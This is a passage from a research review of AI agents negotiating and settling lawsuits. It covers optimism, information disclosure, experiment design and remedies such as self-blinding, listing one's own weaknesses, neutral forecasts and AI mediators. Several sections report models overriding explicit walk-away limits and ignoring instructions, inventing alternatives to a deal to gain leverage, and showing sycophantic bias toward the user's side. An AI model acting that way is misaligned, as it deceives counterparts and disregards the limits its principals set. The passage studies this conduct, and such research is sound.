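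Some agents knew the other side's limit, while others knew only the range it came from. For example, a buyer might know only that the seller's lowest price for the rice was between $1.20 and $2.10. Agents that knew only the range opened with a price beyond the other side's true limit in 66% to 71% of negotiations, compared with 5% to 7% when both sides knew both limits.

Even so, every model reached a deal at least 97.5% of the time, whatever its agents knew. Uninformed agents made more ambitious first offers than informed ones and got better prices, even though they moved further from those offers. Buyers running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 captured 70% of the joint gain when only the seller knew both sides' limits, compared with 52% when both sides knew them. This resembles Bar-Gill's argument that overconfident lawyers can win better settlements.

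An extreme opening does not prove that an agent is optimistic. A buyer can open at $1.40 to leave room to move, without expecting the seller to accept. Miceli-Barone and colleagues recorded the offers but not what the agents thought the other side would accept. The number of rounds allowed may also have mattered, since most deals took two to five. Agents with time for only one or two offers might have failed much more often after the same openings.

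### Failures without mistaken beliefs

When agents have no chance to revise their offers, too much knowledge can be as harmful as too little. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested how ten models responded to different amounts of information about one another. In one experiment, an auction, three buyers and three sellers each named a single price. A computer matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second-highest with the second-lowest and so on. Each pair traded if the bid was at least as high as the asking price.

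In one version, the agents knew only how the buyers and sellers ranked by value and cost, and in another they knew the exact figures. With exact figures, the share of possible gains that the agents realised fell from 94.6% to 64.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, from 97.4% to 62.1% for Grok 4.7 and from 98.9% to 91.0% for GPT-5.1, but hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 5.

The cause was more aggressive pricing. Suppose a buyer values an item at $100 and the seller's cost is $40. If they know only the rankings, the buyer might bid $80 and the seller might ask for $60, so they trade. If they know the exact figures, the buyer may bid $50 because the seller would still make a profit, and the seller may ask for $90 because the buyer would still gain. They then fail to trade and lose a joint gain of $60. With exact figures, sellers asked for prices further above their costs in all ten models, and buyers bid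 further below their values in nine of the ten. For Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, the computer still matched buyers and sellers who could have realised more than 99% of the gains, but many of those buyers bid less than their sellers asked.

Every agent in the full-information auction knew what the others could afford, so optimism about values cannot explain the failures, but optimism about behaviour could. Each agent still had to guess how much the others would concede, and a buyer and a seller who both expected the other to be generous would fail to agree in just this way. Erdogan and colleagues did not ask the agents what prices they expected.

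When one buyer bargained with one seller and they could answer each other, knowing both sides' exact limits often had the opposite effect and led to more deals. GPT-5.1's agents reached a deal 70% of the time when they knew only whether a profitable price existed, and 93.3% of the time when they knew both limits and could exchange up to four messages. With up to six messages, Grok 4.7's agents went from 80% to 100%, although their deals became much less equal. Each figure comes from only 30 negotiations. The extra deals suggest that uncertainty about the other side's limit caused some of the failures when the limits were hidden. But revealing the limits removes both reasonable uncertainty and excessive optimism, so this experiment cannot separate their effects.

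A negotiator with accurate beliefs may also accept frequent refusals in exchange for better terms, as the plaintiff does in Bebchuk's model. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), published by Google DeepMind, compared 216 people, several language models and custom-built programs that updated their beliefs by the rules of probability. The programs earned the most by making aggressive proposals that the other players often rejected. The language models were more conservative.

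Training can also make agents more aggressive. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to maximise its own profit as both buyer and seller. Two copies of the trained model closed fewer deals than two copies of the original, and so lost up to 14% of the available gains. The agents had the same information before and after training. The researchers rewarded profit rather than accurate beliefs, so training may have changed how the model bargained without changing what it expected.

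Sometimes an agent's instructions are enough to make negotiations fail, even without optimistic beliefs. In a negotiation competition run by a team at MIT, one contestant told an agent called "The Art of the Deal" to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents routinely walked away from it, MIT Sloan reports. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) found the same pattern in simulated legal disputes, where agents with a competitive style settled less often than those with a compromising or collaborative one and faced a higher risk of litigation. Giving the parties more turns to bargain improved the success rate only slightly.

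Someone who saw only the offers in these experiments could easily mistake toughness for optimism. An agent that refuses $50,000 may expect to win in court, or it may be following an instruction to be ruthless.

### Reservation values that agents do not have to work out

The main limitation of this evidence is that agents in most experiments are told what a failed negotiation is worth to them. They don't have to forecast a verdict, so they cannot be optimistic about their outside options.

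| Experiment | What an agent knows about having no deal | What it has to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | It gains nothing | Counterpart's limit, urgency and attitude |
| Miceli-Barone and colleagues | It gains nothing | Counterpart's limit, unless disclosed |
| Cosentino and colleagues | It is as bad as the worst permitted contract | Counterpart's priorities |
| Erdogan and colleagues (auction) | It gains nothing | The prices others will name |
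| Liang and Xu | It earns nothing | Demand, if it is the seller |

Fixed limits let researchers count missed deals and rule out differences in preferences as an explanation of the results. But they also mean the evidence that beliefs have little effect on bargaining concerns only beliefs about the counterpart. Beliefs about the outside option could have a stronger effect, because they determine whether an agent should accept an offer.

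Some agents agree to deals that break the limits they were given. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) gave each party in a group negotiation a walk-away value and counted agreements that broke it. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.4 mini reached agreement in 99.5% of negotiations, but its rate of invalid agreements was 67.8%. With reasoning, it agreed almost as often, and the invalid rate fell to 14.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, also with reasoning, had no invalid agreements but reached agreement in only 47% of negotiations.

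*Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) compared language models with simple programs that played the same types of freight carrier. Two of the types were tough bargainers who were supposed to walk away after eight or nine rounds. In these roles, the programs reached a deal 4.4% of the time and the language models 63% of the time, apparently because the models sometimes ignored the instruction to walk away.

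An agent that overrides an explicit limit might override one based on its own forecast even more readily. If so, optimism would cause fewer failed negotiations than the cost calculation implies, and more settlements would leave a client worse off than a trial would. The strongest models seem to keep to their limits more reliably. In the TERMS-Bench negotiations where no deal was possible, 12 of the 13 models never agreed to one, and the other did so about once in 600 attempts. For models like these, an inflated estimate of the outside option could prevent a settlement.

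### What a direct test would look like

The most convincing human evidence comes from the experiment in which some students learned their role before reading the accident file and others learned it afterwards. Nobody appears to have published a version with AI negotiators on both sides, though existing studies cover parts of it. Cho and colleagues assigned legal roles to models but asked for summaries, not forecasts or offers. *Simulating Dispute Mediation* had agents bargain over legal disputes, but varied the agents' style, not their expectations. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) includes a test of "self-serving bias", but it asks models how far their own ability explains a success or failure.

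The original accident file would be a poor choice for a new experiment. Researchers have written about the case and its results for three decades, so that discussion is probably in the models' training data. A better test would use about a hundred new disputes with ambiguous facts. As in the invented lawsuit, each would have a stake of $100,000 and joint trial costs of $30,000. If the agents failed to settle, each side would get the verdict less its fees. The agents would not be told the minimum to accept or the maximum to pay, so they would have to work out their own reservation values.

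Both agents should read the same neutral file rather than their own client's account of events. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of models acting as lawyers talking with clients, found that the models can accept a client's version of the facts without checking it and build a legal argument on it. An agent that had heard only its client's story might be optimistic because of that story rather than its role.

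Half of the pairs would learn their roles before reading the file. The other half would read it, make a forecast and then learn which side they represented. This treatment may be weaker for a language model than for a student, because the file stays in the model's context and the model can in effect reread it from its client's point of view after learning its role. To detect this, the researchers should ask both groups for a new forecast just before bargaining.

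The forecasts should be private. *LLM Rationalis?* reported that some models invented alternatives to a deal to gain leverage, so what an agent tells its opponent is not a reliable guide to what it expects. Every agent should estimate the chance that the plaintiff wins and, in a separate conversation, the chance that the plaintiff loses. If agents for the plaintiff give higher answers to the first question than agents for the defendant, the role has biased them. If each agent's two answers add up to more than 100%, the model is overclaiming, which can happen even when an agent has no assigned role. The agents should also say what settlement they consider fair. Some pairs should make no forecast, in case stating one makes an agent more stubborn.

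The pairs would then bargain for a fixed number of rounds, entering binding offers separately from their messages. If the pairs told their roles early made forecasts that were further apart and settled less often, the result would match the one found in humans. It would have the same weakness, because learning a role early could affect what the agents treat as fair as well as their forecasts.

The researchers would therefore also need to change the forecasts themselves. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) did something similar in the Trust Game, in which one player decides how much money to entrust to another. It replaced agents' own beliefs with different ones to test whether their behaviour would follow. In a lawsuit, an experimenter could privately tell each agent how often the judge sides with plaintiffs in similar cases, for example 70% for the firm's agent and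 30% for the customer's. This information changes what an agent should expect from a trial without changing who deserves to win, so it separates optimism from fairness better than the human experiments did.

The experimenter could create any gap from −20 to 60 points by varying the two numbers. If agents act on their forecasts, settlements should become rare once the gap passes 30 points. If the experimenter cuts the joint trial costs to $10,000, the drop in settlements should start at a gap of 10 points instead. Stubbornness or a harsh negotiating style might lower the overall settlement rate, but probably wouldn't make the point where the drop starts shift with the trial costs.

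Another group of agents should receive, instead of the forecasts, the reservation values they imply, such as "accept nothing below $55,000". If this group settled less often than the agents with forecasts when the settlement range was empty, the agents with forecasts would be failing to turn their beliefs into firm limits.

The two parts of the experiment would be most useful in combination.

| Does an early role widen the gap? | Do imposed gaps prevent settlements? | What the results would suggest |
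|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Optimism from taking a side can cause impasse, if the gap is large enough |
| Yes | No | Models are biased but do not bargain on their forecasts |
| No | Yes | Optimism would cause impasse, but a role alone does not produce it |
| No | No | Failures have other causes |

The experiment would have to be fairly large. In the original human study, 28% of one group and 6% of the other failed to settle. About 40 pairs in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect that big. If the failure rates were 10% and 6%, each group would need about 700 pairs for the same chance. The pairs would also have to cover many disputes, because repeated runs of one dispute tend to end the same way. A test of this size is feasible, since Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 price negotiations.

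## What brings the two sides' estimates closer together?

A remedy for mutual optimism has to shrink the gap between the two sides' estimates until the gap no longer exceeds the cost of a trial, but it need not make either estimate accurate. The best evidence that a remedy can do this comes from studies of people, which used the same motorcycle accident case that students had been arguing over since the early 1990s.

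### Listing the weaknesses in one's own case

In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock and colleagues gave the accident file to 49 pairs of business students, who knew which side they were on as they read it. Students in about half of the pairs then had to list the weaknesses in their own case before predicting the judge's award, while the rest predicted it without listing weaknesses.

| | No exercise (26 pairs) | Listed own weaknesses (23 pairs) |
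|---|---|---|
| Average prediction gap | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that did not settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The gap that remained after the exercise was small enough to be due to chance. But only ten pairs in the experiment failed to settle, nine of them without the exercise, so the true effect on impasse could be much smaller than these percentages suggest. Scientific American reported more modestly that listing the weaknesses in one's own case "helped a bit".

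The result fits older research on overconfidence. In 1980, Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found that people became less overconfident after listing arguments against their own answers. In a lawsuit, each side can write an honest list without helping its opponent, because the opponent doesn't see it. Babcock and colleagues suggest that American judges could use their existing powers to order the exercise at a pretrial conference.

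Other remedies failed. Telling students about the bias had no effect on their predictions or on how often they settled. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Writing an essay about the other side's point of view didn't work either, according to Scientific American. This may be because people can describe an opponent's argument while privately rebutting it, whereas listing weaknesses requires them to name something wrong with their own case.

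The instructions for the successful exercise also warned plaintiffs that judges often award less than plaintiffs expect, and defendants that judges often award more than defendants expect. Warnings alone had failed, so the list probably explains the success, but the experiment did not test a list without a warning.

The experiment also leaves some doubt about why the students settled. Pairs with larger prediction gaps took longer to agree if they had skipped the exercise, but pairs that did it tended to settle quickly even when they still disagreed about what the judge would decide. Thinking about the weaknesses in their own case may have made students more willing to compromise as well as less optimistic. It does not seem to change what people consider fair. When Stark and Milyavsky had law students list the weaknesses in their case, the students' predictions became less biased, but their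 fairness judgements remained biased.

A similar prompt did less for Prasad and Nguyen's debating models, whose closing bets still left a gap of about 40 points.

### What a purchased forecast tells both sides

A neutral forecaster could give both sides the same estimate of the outcome, instead of correcting each side's reading of the case. Companies such as Blue J Legal in Toronto already sell predictions of how courts will apply tax law. Gans asks when a litigant would pay for such a forecast, and what the other side would learn from it. In his model, a single supplier sells a perfect prediction of the verdict, and a buyer who chooses to reveal it can prove it is genuine.

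If either side in the invented lawsuit buys the forecast, both sides learn what it predicts. Suppose the firm buys it. If the forecast predicts that the firm will win, the firm reveals it and the customer pays the full $100,000. If it predicts a loss, the firm keeps quiet. But the customer knows that the firm bought a forecast and would have revealed good news, so it infers the bad news and refuses to pay. The firm, knowing it would lose, drops the case. If the customer buys the forecast instead, it keeps quiet when the forecast predicts that the firm will win, and the firm infers the prediction from that silence.

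If the parties already agree about the odds, neither buys the forecast, because they would settle without it and save the supplier's fee. If they disagree, they may buy it. In the version of the lawsuit where the firm puts its chance of winning at 70% and the customer puts it at 30%, the firm expects to net $55,000 from a trial. With a forecast, it expects a 70% chance of collecting $100,000, worth $70,000, so it would pay up to $15,000 for the forecast. The customer expects to lose $45,000 by going to trial but only $30,000 with a forecast, so it would also pay up to $15,000.

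Both sides want the forecast because each expects it to prove the other wrong. Optimists in Yildiz's models wait for evidence for the same reason. The forecast is bound to disappoint one side, but it lets both avoid a trial.

Each side would still prefer the other to pay for the forecast. Gans avoids this problem by assuming that the two sides' trial costs differ enough. If a trial would cost the firm $25,000 and the customer $5,000, for example, the forecast would be worth $18,000 to the firm and $8,000 to the customer. The supplier could then charge $18,000 and sell only to the firm.

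Optimists may also buy forecasts they don't need. If the estimates are 70% and 50%, the parties can settle for $60,000 without a forecast. But the firm expects to get $70,000 on average once a forecast has settled the disagreement, so it would pay up to $10,000 for one, even though the forecast would prevent no trial and would only change the size of the settlement.

The conclusion about silence depends on everyone knowing who has bought a forecast, which is plausible for an expensive report from a single supplier but much less so if a litigant can ask a language model for a few cents. The customer then cannot tell whether a silent firm received bad news or never asked, and the firm could consult ten models and reveal only the most favourable answer. Commissioning a forecast together would avoid this problem. Gans mentions joint purchase but does not analyse it.

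### How predictable lawsuits are

Real forecasts are far from perfect. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 835,190 filings and orders collected from 102,721 civil cases in 12 American states. A language model extracted information from each document, such as the type of claim and the evidence it mentioned. A statistical model then estimated the chances of a plaintiff win, a plaintiff loss and a settlement, using only what was on record at that point. The researchers trained the statistical model on older cases and tested it on newer ones.

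The outcome the model rated most likely was correct for 61% of documents, compared with 45% for always guessing "settlement". When the model gave a win or a loss more than a 90% chance, it was right 95% to 97% of the time, but it made such confident forecasts for only about one document in twenty. The nearly certain verdict that Gans's model relies on is therefore available in only a small minority of disputes.

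More information improved predictions least in the hardest cases, where the parties would need it most. Lera and colleagues compared the full model with a simpler one that lacked the text of the filings, the outcomes of similar cases, and the records of judges and law firms. When the two models disagreed in the easiest cases, the full model was right 90% of the time and the simpler one 2%. In the hardest cases, they were right about equally often. Disputes over property, intellectual property and business matters were the least predictable, and cases with a company on either side were harder to predict than cases between individuals.

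Waiting didn't help much either. Among cases of similar length, forecasts were no more certain late in the case than at the start. This suggests that litigants gain little on average by delaying in the hope that the record will prove them right, although a single document may occasionally decide a case.

These forecasts also differ from the number a negotiator needs. A reservation value depends on the chance of winning *if the talks fail*, whereas Lera and colleagues forecast how the case will end, settlement included. Suppose the model gives a case a 50% chance of settling, a 20% chance of a win and a 30% chance of a loss. These figures imply that the plaintiff wins 40% of the time when there is no settlement, but 40% might not be its chance of winning if this particular case goes to trial, because the cases that settle may differ from those that don't.

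### Why an uncertain forecast can be enough

A forecast can lead to a settlement even if it leaves the outcome uncertain. If the firm and the customer both accept the forecast, their settlement range is $30,000 wide whether the firm's chance of winning is put at 50% or 95%, because only a disagreement about that chance would narrow the range.

They don't even have to accept the forecast completely. Let f be the forecast, and suppose each side moves a fraction w of the way from its own estimate towards it. The firm's new estimate is (1 − w)p + wf, and the customer's is (1 − w)q + wf. Subtracting one from the other gives

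new gap = (1 − w) × (p − q).

With estimates of 70% and 30%, the gap falls below the 30-point threshold once each side moves more than a quarter of the way toward the forecast, whatever the forecast is. If the forecast is 60% and each side moves halfway, their estimates become 65% and 45%, and any payment between $50,000 and $60,000 suits both. If the forecast is 20%, the estimates become 45% and 25%, and any payment between $30,000 and $40,000 suits both. When the gap is wider, the sides have to trust the forecast more. Prasad and Nguyen's debaters were 67 points apart after their closing speeches, so each side would have to move at least 55% of the way.

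The forecast determines who gets the money, so each side has a reason to reject a number it dislikes. The firm will gladly accept a forecast of 70%, but if the customer rejects it and stays at 30%, their estimates are still 40 points apart. The parties should therefore agree, before seeing the forecast, to accept it. Their optimism might make that easier, since each expects a neutral forecaster to agree with it.

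An uncertain forecast is also easier to reinterpret than a confident one. The strongest evidence behind Lera and colleagues' forecasts was how similar cases had ended, and a litigant can always argue that its own case is different. If the forecast is 50% and each side adjusts it by 20 points in its own favour, their estimates are 40 points apart, as they were before they saw it.

In the court data, settlement was most common at low to moderate levels of uncertainty, where more than half of the documents came from cases that settled, compared with about a quarter for the most predictable cases and a third for the least predictable. This is consistent with the idea that parties can settle without knowing who would win. But Lera and colleagues point out that their measure automatically produces part of the pattern, because nearly certain forecasts usually predict a win or a loss. They also didn't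 show the forecasts to any litigants, so we can't tell from their data how much the forecasts would have influenced the two sides.

### Hiding the client from the model

Students who read the accident file before learning their role made unbiased predictions. Real litigants always know which side they are on, but a language model's developer can hide this from the model by opening a new conversation and removing anything that identifies the client before asking for an estimate.

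In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested this approach on 60 invented disputes over things such as inheritance, loans and shared flats. They used GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. In each prompt, they gave the model both parties' full accounts, labelled one as the user's side and the other as the opponent's, and asked which side it would take. They then swapped the labels without changing the accounts.

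Labelling an account as the user's raised GPT-4.1's preference for it by an average of 9.3 logits, a logarithmic scale of odds. That is enough to turn a 1% chance of choosing that side into 99%. For Qwen, the shift was 16.1. These figures measure how strongly a model favors one word over another, not its estimate of either side's chances in court, so they cannot be converted into a probability gap. But they come from having one model judge the same dispute for each side in turn, a comparison the debates lacked.

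Instructions did not reliably remove the bias. Qwen remained heavily biased whether the researchers told it not to be sycophantic, to ignore which party was the user, or to answer as if it didn't know. GPT-4.1 became less biased under the last two instructions, but telling it not to be sycophantic made it favour the user's opponent by 5.9 logits on average.

Showing a model an anonymous version of the facts may not work either if it has already seen the full version in the same conversation. In a separate test of decisions such as loans and promotions, the researchers compared models' answers with those they gave without ever seeing the applicant's race or gender. GPT-4.1's answers normally differed by 3.9 logits. The difference grew to 7.3 when it saw the full description first and was then told to consider only an anonymous version.

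Giving the model an answer from a copy that had never seen the labels helped. The copy read about "Person D" and "Person Q", and the original model received its verdict before answering the user. GPT-4.1 followed the copy 79% of the time, and somewhat more often when the verdict favoured the user (83%) than when it didn't (76%). Some bias towards the user remained, but it was much smaller than with any of the instructions. Christian and Mazor supplied the copy's verdict themselves because the models seldom consulted a copy about a dispute unprompted, and often gave it too little information when they did.

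An AI negotiator could go further and take its reservation value from the blinded copy, without being able to overrule it. If both sides used the same model and the same file, they would start with nearly the same estimate. Different models could still disagree. Blinding also would not stop a model from overclaiming, so both sides would have to ask the same question, such as "Will the firm win?"

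Confidential facts are harder to handle. If the firm has told its agent about a damaging document that the customer hasn't seen, including the document may reveal whom the copy is working for. If it is left out, the estimate won't reflect something the firm knows.

### Asking for several estimates

Asking a model for several estimates and averaging them might also help. People are sometimes more accurate when they average two of their own guesses. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested a version of this in which a language model gives five estimates in one answer, each with a weight for how likely it is to be right.

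The benefits were small and inconsistent. In the first stage, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, 11 of 45 planned tests confirmed an effect in the predicted direction. Only one of these effects, an increase in error, was large enough to count as meaningful by the study's standard.

A later experiment tested two parts of the method separately and found that the increase in error came from asking for weights. Asking for them raised three measures of error by 2 to 4 percentage points. Using those weights to average the five estimates, instead of counting them equally, changed the errors by less than a tenth of a point.

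Averaging a model's estimates may not remove optimism, because it only cancels errors that point in different directions. If a model acting for the firm estimates a probability at 66%, 68%, 70%, 72% and 74%, the average is still 70%, and a model acting for the customer could just as consistently put the same probability around 30%.

One variation, asking for the probabilities of all outcomes together and then rescaling them to add up to 100%, looks more useful for a lawsuit. Jhang found that on questions with three possible answers that covered every outcome, this reduced one measure of error, though without a confirmed gain in accuracy. For the two outcomes of a trial, rescaling would at least prevent the probabilities from adding up to more than 100%. If a model gave the firm a 60% chance of winning and a 50% chance of losing, rescaling would change these to about 55% and 45%, and both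 sides could use the same pair of numbers.

Researchers have tested blinding, multiple estimates and warnings about optimism only on single questions. The warnings slightly lowered GPT-5.4's estimates. Reminding debaters that the odds were even reduced their bets, but in a contest where nobody could settle. Having students list weaknesses is the only method with evidence that it both narrows the gap in forecasts and prevents impasse.

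### Mediators that calm people down

A third party can also help without changing anyone's forecast. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people play an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. GPT-4o played the buyer, who wanted a refund, and each side had posted a bad review of the other. They could bargain over the refund, the reviews and apologies. Some pairs had no mediator, some had a mediator run by GPT-5 models, and some had a human mediator, one of 50 non-professionals recruited online. Mediators could see how much each side cared about each issue.

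Talks failed in 47.3% of disputes with an AI mediator, 54.2% with no mediator and 58.0% with a human mediator. These differences could easily be due to chance. Detecting a true difference between 47% and 54% would take about 800 disputes in each group, and this experiment had between 50 and 59.

The AI mediator had a clearer effect on emotions. Another model scored the anger, fear and sadness in the sellers' messages, and the total fell from 0.24 just before the AI mediator spoke to 0.18 just afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 1. Human mediators produced no significant change. The model's scores agreed moderately with people's ratings of anger but hardly at all with their ratings of fear. The AI mediator also suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. This may have led to better deals when the two sides cared about different things, but the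 evidence was borderline.

This dispute had no equivalent of a verdict. A seller who walked away received no bonus, so nobody had to forecast a court's decision, and Hale and Gratch did not ask the sellers what they expected the buyer to accept. The experiment shows that an AI mediator can affect tempers and introduce new terms, but two AI negotiators who disagree about how a judge will rule may have no tempers to calm.

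### Simulated mediation of legal disputes

*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* describes AgentMediation, a system that simulates mediation between AI agents. It starts from 330 real civil disputes published by China's Supreme People's Court. Language models play the parties and the mediator, who proposes a solution after hearing both sides. The parties discuss it for up to five rounds, and the mediation succeeds if all of them accept the final version. The researchers ran more than 14,000 simulations, varying the instructions the parties received about how to behave.

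| Style assigned | Success if one party has it | Success if all parties have it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 82% |
| Compromising | 95% | 99% |
| Collaborating | 93% | 99% |
| Accommodating | 88% | 97% |
| Avoiding | 54% | 37% |
| Competing | 29% | 11% |

A single competitive party was enough to make most mediations fail. The researchers also rewrote the disputes to emphasise different causes. The success rate fell to 53% when the cause was a conflict over information and to 36% when it was misconduct. Every rewritten version had a lower success rate than the original disputes, so part of the fall may be because the rewriting made the disputes more serious.

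AgentMediation doesn't test optimism, since its agents didn't forecast a verdict and the researchers set no cost for going to court. A mediator could in principle bring the parties' forecasts closer together by explaining how the law applies to their case, and AgentMediation can give its mediator a tool for searching legal sources. With ten search results, the share of relevant laws that the main model cited rose from 30% to 36%. But this test assessed the mediator's citations, not whether the parties changed their minds or settled more often.

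### A neutral model that learns both sides' interests

In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) tested a third party that changes only the terms of a deal. They had 344 people negotiate the sale of a web address in pairs. In one group, GPT-4.1 interviewed the buyer and the seller separately and confidentially after they had agreed. It then proposed a revised contract, which replaced the original only if both accepted it.

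Both sides accepted the model's proposal in 65 of 75 pairs. The model kept the price the same in 73 of its 75 proposals and added other terms, such as a closing date, a payment schedule or help with the transfer. Every proposal included such terms, compared with 16% of the pairs' own agreements. People in this group rated their satisfaction with the final deal at 5.6 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.9 for those who kept their original deal. Some of that difference may come from the attention of being interviewed, since the other group had no interview.

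Whether honesty is safe depends on timing. A buyer with an urgent product launch will hide the deadline while the price is still being negotiated, because the seller could use it to charge more. Once the price is fixed and the buyer can refuse any change, revealing the deadline can only help. Full disclosure during bargaining is riskier, as the failed trades in the auction by Erdogan and colleagues showed.

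Because the model acts only after the two sides have agreed, it cannot help when talks fail. But the kind of term it adds could, in principle, overcome mutual optimism without changing either side's beliefs. In the invented lawsuit with estimates of 70% and 30%, the firm wants at least $55,000 and the customer will pay at most $45,000. Suppose the customer needs another batch of the firm's goods and could buy them elsewhere at the same price. The order would earn the firm a profit of $12,000, so if the settlement includes it, the firm can accept as little as $43,000 in cash. The two sides can then settle, although their estimates still differ by 40 percentage points.

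The neutral model could suggest this only if it learned about the order before the parties agreed on a payment, when the customer might prefer to keep it as a bargaining chip. Yang and Nyarko cite Fey and Ramsay's 2010 finding that adding a mediator does not by itself give rational parties a reason to reveal what they know.
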